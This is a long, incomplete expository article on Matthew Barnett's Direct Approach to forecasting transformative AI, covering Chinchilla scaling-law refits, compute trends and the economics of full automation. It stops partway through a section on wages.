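# Matthew Barnett: the Direct Approach to forecasting AI, and views on automation, alignment and AI rights

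## Barnett's work at Epoch AI and the scaling laws it builds on

Matthew Barnett is a forecaster and essayist who writes about when AI will be able to do most human work, and what will happen to people and AIs after that. Much of this writing concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if it were widely deployed. Barnett and the economist Tamay Besiroglu devised the Direct Approach, a way of estimating how much computing power it would take to train such a system. Barnett also argues that AIs will probably be fairly easy to align with human aims, that they should have legal rights, and that automating all work would leave most people better off.

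The job board Welcome to the Jungle lists Barnett as a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, and as a former staff researcher at Epoch AI, data scientist at the forecasting site Metaculus and script writer for the video channel Rational Animations. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies the trends behind AI progress, such as the growth of computing power. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces where AI agents learn to do jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, all from Epoch, launched the company on 17 April 2025 with *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025). Barnett had already left Epoch, according to *Mechanize founder aims to replace human* (2025), a news report from that month, while the other two stayed for a few more weeks.

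Barnett has also posted regularly on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, public sites where researchers and amateurs argue about AI. He first published the Direct Approach there, in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, along with most of his essays on AI rights.

Barnett's signed work at Epoch was technical at first and later economic. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* credits the Direct Approach to Barnett and Besiroglu (2023). A year later, Barnett was one of four co-authors on *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which re-examined the best-known formula relating a language model's performance to its size and training data. In early 2025, Barnett wrote a series of economic essays for Epoch's newsletter, Gradient Updates. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates how much output would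 grow if AI did every job task that needs only a computer. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) is about pay, and Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written with Erdil, is about where the growth would come from.

Two more of the newsletter essays bear on forecasting. The first, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, responded to commentators who thought the Chinese lab DeepSeek's cheaply trained models would reduce demand for AI chips. (Its author calls the remote-work estimate "my" argument, so the essay is Barnett's.) Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, yet spending on computing power had risen more than a thousandfold over the same period. Barnett gives two reasons. Better algorithms also raise the return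 on the largest training runs, and cheaper AI can replace other things firms pay for, above all labour. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so if AI could do all work, spending on hardware could rise a hundredfold as a share of the economy. Barnett concedes that the argument fails if AI stalls at the level of chatbots, in which case spending would flatten, as spending on ordinary computers did after 2000.

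The other, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, was published in February 2025 and is about models that learn by trial and reward to work through problems at length. Barnett expected them to excel at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. He gave about a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI could take any mathematical statement and, within 30 days, prove or disprove it more reliably than any individual mathematician. He thought agents that can reliably operate office software would take longer because feedback on such work is slow and expensive.

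Nearly all of this work assumes that models improve at a predictable rate as computing power increases. The evidence for that assumption comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data.

### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The surprise of the token that does come next is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprise per token over a large body of real text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

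No model can get this number down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Someone who knew exactly how likely each continuation was would still not know which one the writer had picked. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's, the loss splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The second is the KL divergence, the extra loss that comes from the model differing from the real source of the text. For example, a source that emits one of two tokens with equal chance has an entropy of 0.693. A model that wrongly gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.916, so its KL divergence is 0.223, which is the only part of the loss that training can remove.

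Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training a standard language model takes roughly $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more data.

### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind set out to find the best way to make that choice. They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results by three methods. In one they held model sizes fixed and varied the data. In another they held compute fixed and varied the size. The third method was to fit a formula to all the runs at once:

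$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the final loss, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by finite data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. If $\alpha$ is 0.35, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts $A/N^{\alpha}$ by a little more than half.

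The Direct Approach depends on interpreting $E$ as the entropy of text and the two penalties as the KL divergence. This interpretation is exactly right only if a model of this type would match the source perfectly in the limit of scaling. Otherwise, $E$ also includes some KL divergence that scaling cannot reduce.

The formula also shows how to divide compute between parameters and data. Minimising $L$ for a fixed $6ND$ gives the condition $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the best model size grows as compute to the power $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the two exponents are equal, $a$ is one half and a developer should scale parameters and data at the same rate. Hoffmann's group reached that conclusion and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed larger models, and 20 tokens per parameter became an industry rule of thumb.

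### The 2024 replication

The third method did not quite agree with the other two. Taken at face value, its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the team had used 20. Its error bars were also strangely narrow, with a reported interval for $a$ of 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered it from the paper's scatter plot. They converted the plot into a vector file, then read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more training runs, excluded five with very little data for their size (under 0.4 tokens per parameter), and refitted the formula to the other 240.

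| Constant | Hoffmann's group (2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| $a$, as reported | 0.454 | 0.5126 (0.02) |

The floor $E$ and the data exponent $\beta$ differ by far more than chance would explain, but the other three constants, taken one at a time, do not. With the new values, the formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the third method now agrees with the other two and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

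The clearest sign of a problem was that the published error bars were too narrow. The refit implies an 80% interval for $a$ about 0.05 wide, some fifty times the published width. Since statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the published one would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, and Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500.

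One of the original paper's lead authors then gave the explanation. When fitting the formula, the team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. This put the quantity being minimised on the wrong scale for the optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, so the optimizer stopped before finding them. The same thing happened each time the team refitted the formula to resampled data to measure how uncertain the constants were. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so they looked very certain.

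Rounding caused the rest of the error and most of the poor fit. The body of the 2022 paper prints $\beta$ as 0.28, while a comment in the paper's source file has 0.2849. Because the formula raises a number of around 100 billion to this power, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%. Restoring the missing digits closes nearly nine-tenths of the gap in log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) between the printed formula and the refit. The remaining gap is still far too large to be due to chance, with a p-value of about $10^{-16}$.

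For a forecaster, the change in the floor matters more than the token ratio. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original constants give a predicted loss of 1.92, which is 0.23 above the floor. The refit gives 1.97, only 0.16 above its floor. If the model and its data were each 30 times larger, the gap would be 0.08 with the original constants and 0.05 with the new ones. Anyone who treats this gap as the distance between a model and human text will get a noticeably shorter distance from the corrected law.

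The refit is also uncertain. The standard error on $E$ is 0.03, about a fifth of the gap the refit implies between Chinchilla's loss and $E$. Including the five discarded runs raises $E$ to 1.89 and $\beta$ to 0.452, although the recommended ratio only rises to about 26 tokens per parameter. For training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 were consistent with their fit.

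### Later checks

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a different flaw in the 2022 paper. They recalculated the parameter counts of 50 of its models from their published dimensions. The standard formula gave a different count from the printed one for all 50, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A modified formula that counts more parameters in one part of the model reproduces 44 of the 50 printed counts. They then ran the replication's code on all three sets of counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

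Schaeffer and colleagues also corrupted the parameter counts on purpose, to see how wrong they would have to be before the advice failed. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the recommended ratio but leaves it constant as budgets grow. Adding a fixed number to every count does more harm, because it distorts small models much more than large ones and so changes the shape of the curve. This mistake is realistic because researchers differ on whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. Across the range they tried, $\alpha$ varied from 0.199 to 0.481 and $E$ from 1.565 to 1.897. The ends of that range are extreme (about 40 million parameters added or removed, when the smallest model has 42 million), and they reasonably conclude that developers can still trust Chinchilla. But developers need only the ratio, while forecasters need the floor and the exponents, which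 changed a good deal.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested the extrapolation directly. They used the usual method to fit the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of training runs, including the set that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from the chart. Then they searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset.

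Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the usual method left fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. But better optimization does not solve the problem, because on artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 74.6-fold in the compute they implied. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that divides the possible constants into regions, rules out every region that provably contains no good fit, and reports the full range of forecasts from the remaining regions.

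Their factors compare the most extreme curves that fit, so two independent analysts' estimates would usually differ by less. Still, the Direct Approach extends the curve much further than 300-fold and estimates compute from the far end. An estimate based on a single fit could therefore be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, even if its other assumptions are correct.

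## How the Direct Approach gets from prediction error to a date

Barnett first used prediction error to forecast the arrival of human-level AI in *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021). He measured progress by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss in bits, and treated the entropy of English as human-level performance. Claude Shannon had estimated that entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character in the early 1950s. Barnett collected the record results on several language benchmarks, drew straight lines through them, and worked out when each line would reach 0.6 bits. One way of fitting the lines gave a median date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024, though one benchmark gave 2034. He concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s.

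A loss equal to the entropy of text is too strict a threshold. A model that reached it would predict text perfectly, which no person can do, and under the Chinchilla law no finite amount of compute would bring the loss that low. The Direct Approach therefore estimates how close to the entropy is close enough.

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, presented their method as an alternative to Biological Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from six biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain does. Barnett and Besiroglu object that the result spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that such a forecast covers only the arrival of human-level AI, so nobody can check it against anything earlier. Their method applies to any task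 that a model can learn by predicting sequences. A researcher could use it to estimate the compute needed for noughts and crosses, chess or Go, and compare the estimates with the compute those games actually took.

### Imitation as an upper bound

The method assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be at least as good at the task, because the expert could use any defect to tell them apart. A model can also match or surpass people without imitating them, as when a Go program beats every human player with moves that no human would make. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match them.

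Barnett chose scientific research as the transformative task and simplified it to writing papers. Real research also involves experiments, and a model could write a convincing paper about an experiment that never took place. Barnett answers that a paper judged to be good and free of fraud presumably comes from a process that carried out all the essential steps. This argument depends heavily on the judge's ability, and the Direct Approach does allow the judge any tools and unlimited time. But the compute estimates assume a judge who misses most of the evidence, and it is much less clear that a model that fools such a judge is competent.

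### How the judge's test works

Suppose the judge reads one token at a time and initially considers a human and a model equally likely to have written the text. An ideal judge knows how probable each token is under both sources. After each token, the judge adds the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities to a running score, and stops when the score reaches the threshold for a chosen level of confidence. For 90% confidence, the threshold is plus or minus ln 9, or about 2.2.

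On average, each token moves the score towards the truth by an amount equal to the KL divergence. If $\gamma$ is the level of confidence, the expected number of tokens is roughly

$$k_{\text{ideal}} \approx \frac{(2\gamma-1)\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The factor $2\gamma-1$ accounts for cases where the judge stops on the wrong side. At 90% confidence, the numerator is 1.76. Halving the KL divergence doubles the text the judge needs.

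This derivation assumes independent samples, but words in a text depend on the words before them. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics do not change over time and a long enough sample represents the whole. Under that assumption, the average evidence per token still converges to the KL divergence.

Human judges are worse than the ideal one, so the paper multiplies $k_{\text{ideal}}$ by a slowdown factor. A slowdown of 50 means a person needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge does. The result is the model's k-performance, the average number of tokens a human judge must read to tell its output reliably from an expert's. In the paper's example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program would pass for a grandmaster in almost any single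 game.

For science, Epoch AI based the threshold on the length of a typical paper. The average paper in 2014 ran to 8.4 pages, which at 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token comes to 5,600 tokens. (Epoch's footnote has "tokens/word", but the total is right only the other way round.)

### A worked example

This calculation applies the paper's formulas to Chinchilla but does not appear in the paper. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor with the exponents rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, as Epoch used them, or 0.23 with the unrounded constants. Dividing 1.76 by 0.25 gives about 7, so an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to reach 90% confidence. A judge who is 50 times slower would need about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

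To fool the slower judge for 5,600 tokens, a model would have to bring the gap down to 1.76 × 50 / 5,600, or 0.0157. Dividing compute between parameters and data in the best way gives these requirements:

| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Training tokens | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Training compute | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Extra compute to double k-performance | about 90-fold | about 50-fold |

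Restoring the missing digits of the original exponents lowers the first estimate to 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues lowers it about a hundredfold. Most of that drop comes from the data requirement, which falls from about 36,000 times the size of Chinchilla's training set to about 500 times.

The relation between compute and k-performance is a power law. Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear, and it is a straight line on their chart, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. With the original constants, k-performance grows as compute to the power 0.15, so each doubling of k-performance takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 350 tokens to 5,600 takes four doublings.

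The same power law greatly magnifies any uncertainty about the judge. Epoch's default slowdown factor has a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290. The threshold has an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers. Both ranges come from polls of Epoch's staff. If the two quantities are independent, they produce an 80% interval for compute about 18 orders of magnitude wide, even with the scaling law held fixed. That is hardly narrower than the spread Barnett and Besiroglu criticised in Cotra's forecast, though they can fairly claim the advantage that experiments could narrow theirs.

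### From compute to a date

Epoch's interactive model compares the compute requirement with the effective compute available each year. Effective compute is the product of three quantities:

- **Spending.** The largest training run starts at about $60 million in 2023. Spending then grows towards a limit of between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels.
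- **Hardware.** A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, and more each year as chips improve. Chips designed more narrowly for AI add further gains, up to a limit.
- **Algorithms.** Efficiency improves by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a rate measured in computer vision. The model adjusts this for other kinds of AI and also caps the total gain.

Epoch makes two adjustments to the compute requirement. The first accounts for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP not having produced transformative AI by 2023. Epoch assumes that each year spent at a given scale carries some chance of success, and that this chance rises with compute. Years without success therefore also reduce the probability assigned to nearby levels. Simply cutting off everything below 10²⁵ FLOP would create an abrupt jump in the distribution, because it would leave slightly higher levels untouched.

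The other adjustment turns an upper bound into something closer to a central estimate. It multiplies the bound's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, a fraction chosen by judgement. A requirement of 10³² FLOP therefore becomes 10³⁰. Epoch's reason for the adjustment is that the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude if deep learning remains the dominant approach.

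Epoch then runs the simulation many times and counts how often effective compute passes the requirement. The published results give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median year of 2029. Epoch says these results illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and are not the authors' all-things-considered views.

Barnett's own views in 2023 were more cautious. He first gave a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and about 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper bound. Later that year he centred his estimate for 2023 algorithms on 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. After allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong, he put his median date for transformative AI 20 to 30 years away. He had also written that the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

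Epoch's page contains two discrepancies. In the main text, spending grows by 146% to 246% a year, but the equations in the appendix imply 34% to 91%. According to the page's update log, the lower range was an earlier guess that Epoch replaced in October 2023, so the appendix is probably out of date. The page also gives the constant $A$ as 306, which looks like a misprint because Hoffmann's group published 406.4. If the simulation used 306, the compute requirement would be lower by a factor of 2.3, a small change compared with the effect of the exponents. Lowering $\beta$ by one of Epoch's standard deviations (0.05), from 0.28 to 0.23, raises the requirement in the worked example from 3 × 10³¹ to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

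### Objections and sensitivity tests

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the paper before its release, called the approach elegant and recommended publication, but questioned the assumptions about the judge (Sempere 2023, *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*). One of his concerns was that a nearly perfect model might still make an occasional glaring mistake, as image generators did with hands. The formula instead assumes that evidence builds up gradually.

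Sempere did not expect this to introduce much error, but it could matter a good deal once the slowdown factor is applied. Suppose a model's only fault is that it sometimes writes a word no person would write there. A gap of 0.0157 then corresponds to one such word in every 64. A human judge would notice the first one immediately, long before reaching 5,600 tokens. A constant slowdown factor is plausible only if the remaining differences are subtle and spread evenly through the text.

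Sempere also thought that judges who know they react to evidence at a fiftieth of the proper strength could correct for this by reacting more strongly. The paper partly answers the objection with a second account of human judgement, in which people notice only a fraction of the evidence. This account gives the same result on average, and judges cannot correct for evidence they never noticed. Sempere suspected that people also make outright errors and sometimes take evidence to point the wrong way, which neither account includes.

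Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence. Epoch's model still used a staff poll to estimate this number.

Sempere also had doubts about ergodicity, because a text that reports a new discovery may not follow the statistics of earlier texts, and because it is unclear whether the assumption covers all the texts people could write or only those they have written. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that natural language is not really stationary or ergodic, but defend the assumption as a useful approximation. Sempere accepted the assumption as one more condition on the forecast.

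A commenter on Barnett's original post pointed out that the loss is an average over all the text in the training set. If developers have already used nearly every scientific paper, adding more web pages could keep lowering the loss without making the model better at science. Barnett had already acknowledged that a scaling law fitted to internet text might be a poor guide to scientific reasoning, and that the method needed measurements on better text. The objection still stands, and the worked example makes it more pressing, since training would need 500 times Chinchilla's data even with the refitted constants.

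Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, tested how much the dates depend on the polled inputs. In May 2024 it found a default median of 2033. Assuming sharper judges moved the median to 2039 with a slowdown between 5 and 100, and to 2076 with a slowdown between 2 and 5. Raising the threshold tenfold, to about ten papers, moved it to 2057. Changes in the other direction made little difference, because the model already assumes that 10²⁵ FLOP was not enough.

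Convergence Analysis also put the five refitted Chinchilla constants into an older version of the code. The median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, the same hundredfold drop as in the worked example.

Different inputs can give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar used forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk as inputs. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters expected slower algorithmic progress than Epoch did, and they expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch's default at the time of 34% to 91%. Their inputs moved the median date from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. Spending growth made the largest difference.

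Those forecasts closed in October 2022, before some of the research that Epoch used, and the spending forecast has turned out far too low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, or by 250%, which is slightly above even Epoch's revised range.

The tournament forecasts also suggest a disagreement with the model that better inputs would not resolve. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the chance that world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in one year, they gave 3.75%. For the experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%. Both groups apparently doubted that enough compute would lead to growth on that scale.

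### The forecast in late 2026

The compute half of the model has been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers publish little about their newest models, so Epoch AI sometimes has to infer compute from benchmark scores. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a rougher estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The spending and hardware figures in Epoch's model imply a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and fivefold annual growth would bring that to 3 × 10²⁷ in 2026. Actual runs are probably somewhat smaller.

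Algorithms have improved as well. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Barnett's central estimate of 10³² is nearly 4,000 times larger. At the combined growth rate of 15-fold a year, effective compute would reach it around the end of 2029. The refitted version of the worked example gives a requirement less than ten times larger than the 2026 run's effective compute.

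Growth may not continue at that rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, so training runs can keep growing fivefold a year only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also projects that a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would have less than a quarter of the data it needs.

A more basic difficulty is that developers now rely less on imitation. Each earlier GPT model used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. Another such step would have taken GPT-5 to 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI broke the pattern. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward that produces reasoning models. According to *Summary of Epoch's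 AI timelines podcast*, Barnett sees the scaling of compute and data, especially in reinforcement learning, as a key driver of progress.

The Chinchilla law does not describe the returns to reinforcement learning, so a total that includes compute spent on reinforcement learning is not comparable with a threshold for text prediction. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more capable while lowering its k-performance, because it can make the model's writing easier to recognise.

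By late 2026 AI systems had proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Imitating existing papers, however well, could not have produced those proofs. On the figures above, the systems also had far less compute than the original constants imply is needed to imitate a single paper. This is consistent with the estimate being an upper bound, since Barnett and Besiroglu always said that a model could be competent without passing for human. But it shows that the bound was very loose in mathematics, and the 5/7 rescaling was only a guess at how loose.

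Mathematics is also the favourable case in Barnett's essay on reasoning models, because a computer can check a proof. For work with slow or disputed feedback, developers still depend more on human examples, so the compute needed to imitate humans may be closer to what the work actually requires.

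## Full automation: growth, wages and whether people gain

Barnett argues that AI workers would make the economy grow faster because everyone can use an idea at the same time, and because investment can multiply AI workers in a way it cannot multiply people. The Direct Approach gives dates for transformative AI but does not explain why growth would speed up.

If a country doubled its workers, machines and buildings, it could produce twice as much with the ideas it already had. The extra workers would also have new ideas, which everyone could use, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. A country cannot get this effect today just by investing, because investment buys machines, and each extra machine adds less output when the same number of people run them all. If AI can do the work, investment in chips and robots also increases the number of workers.

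In a simplified model of full automation, output is $Y = AX$, where $X$ is the combined stock of AI workers and machines and $A$ is the level of technology. If the economy invests a fraction $s$ of its output, $X$ grows at a rate of $sA$ a year, ignoring wear and tear. Doubling $A$ therefore doubles the growth rate, and a larger economy also improves $A$ faster. Erdil and Barnett say in their Epoch AI essay on broad automation that growth could become ten or more times faster than it is today.

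### When growth might pass 5% a year

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast that Epoch released in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts of when US growth would exceed 5% a year over several years. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away, or about 2035 to 2040, and Erdil's was about 2055 to 2060.

Barnett argued that the barriers to AI in game-playing, language and mathematics had each fallen quickly once developers applied enough computing power. He thought perhaps only one or two barriers remained, chiefly agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something goes wrong, and that reinforcement learning on a much larger scale might overcome that within years. Erdil replied that the earlier successes had required about nine orders of magnitude of growth in compute over a decade, which developers could not repeat. He said another three orders of magnitude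 might solve one more problem, which might not be agency.

Erdil also gave an evolutionary reason for expecting agency to be hard to automate. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more compute and software progress to go from ordinary club player to world champion. Human brains differ far less than that, so evolution has probably not optimised people for chess. People differ much less in how well they handle objects or get through a day's errands than in chess, which suggests that those abilities have evolved over a long time and will be hard to automate. Barnett largely agreed, and suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a test.

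The models of early 2025 provided many examples. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a stuck player what to do. Barnett had watched a web-browsing agent get stuck in loops on pages that a chatbot could have explained. In another test, a password worth $3 was in one of ten files, and opening each file cost $1. Opening the first file returns 30 cents on average, so the best choice is to open none, but the models opened files.

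Erdil had already cut his estimate for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted. When Barnett asked why he did not move all the way to the shorter estimate, Erdil said he had not changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. The theorems AI has proved since then do not settle the matter, because Erdil had already granted rapid progress in mathematics and doubted it would carry over to agency.

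Barnett was less sure about very fast growth than about capable AI. Even if AI matched people at everything and ran on $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, he gave only a 70% to 80% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year. His median date for such growth was 20 years away or slightly more. In a later comment, he gave a median of around 2045 for AI that could speed up world growth tenfold.

### Ordinary work or research

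Leaders of AI companies often expect most of AI's benefit to come through science. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a data center". Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, answered with figures on past growth. US labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research about the same, so R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. Extra capital per worker accounts for about half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how account for much of the rest.

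These figures probably understate the role of research. In standard growth models, firms keep adding capital per worker only because better technology keeps raising the return on capital. If the effect of that added capital is attributed to technology, the share due to R&D rises from a fifth to about half. But Erdil and Barnett also make an argument that does not depend on this accounting. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company selling AI workers has a far larger market outside research.

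They also think research will be hard to automate. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and that only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. Research also depends on the rest of the economy. Barnett has since written that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale.

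AI research might be different, because AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress. Erdil and Barnett reply that researchers also need chips for experiments, and that better ideas may be a poor substitute for more chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that the scarcer input holds back output. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, and at that value a burst of self-improvement would end before software became ten times more efficient. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

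A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, makes the opposite case. AI researchers are expensive, so they are worth replacing even while AI workers cost a lot to run. In research, occasional brilliant results can also make up for many failures. Few regulations protect researchers' jobs, and AI companies have years of their own code and records to train on. Better chip design could add a second feedback loop. Even if ordinary automation adds more to output, governments may care more about research that gives them a military advantage.

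The cost argument will probably weaken quickly, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The other arguments are stronger, and the military one does not conflict with Erdil and Barnett's claim about economic value. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a similar split. Some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards fully automating that research, and others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

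### Robots and the evidence on jobs

Full automation also needs machines that can do physical work, and Barnett expects slow progress there. In 2026 he wrote that he was "pretty confident" robots would not replace 10% of current manual labour by 2030. He argued that robotics has too little training data and that generating more in simulation takes a lot of compute. He also doubted that, if AI stopped improving in 2027, adapting it to robots and other uses could still push economic growth above 5% a year.

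Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) supports that caution. Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which take up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Robots or language models can do tasks that account for about 80% of all working time. But robots compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks, and if robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Barnett's growth argument implies that prices will fall faster once AI helps to design and build the robots, but AI has to start doing so before prices can reflect it.

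Anthropic found that over 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots lost more in wages and employment than other jobs. Language models may at first shift pay towards manual work instead. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower, while pay in other jobs grows faster.

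Hardware supply is another limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. The upper figure for frontier models is about the size of the US labour force.

### Why wages could fall below subsistence

A much larger AI workforce would compete with people for work. In a January 2025 essay, Barnett estimated a chance of about 1 in 3 that human wages would fall below subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive, before 2045, and about 2 in 3 that they would do so before 2125.

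His argument starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, labour $L$ and capital $K$:

$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b}$$

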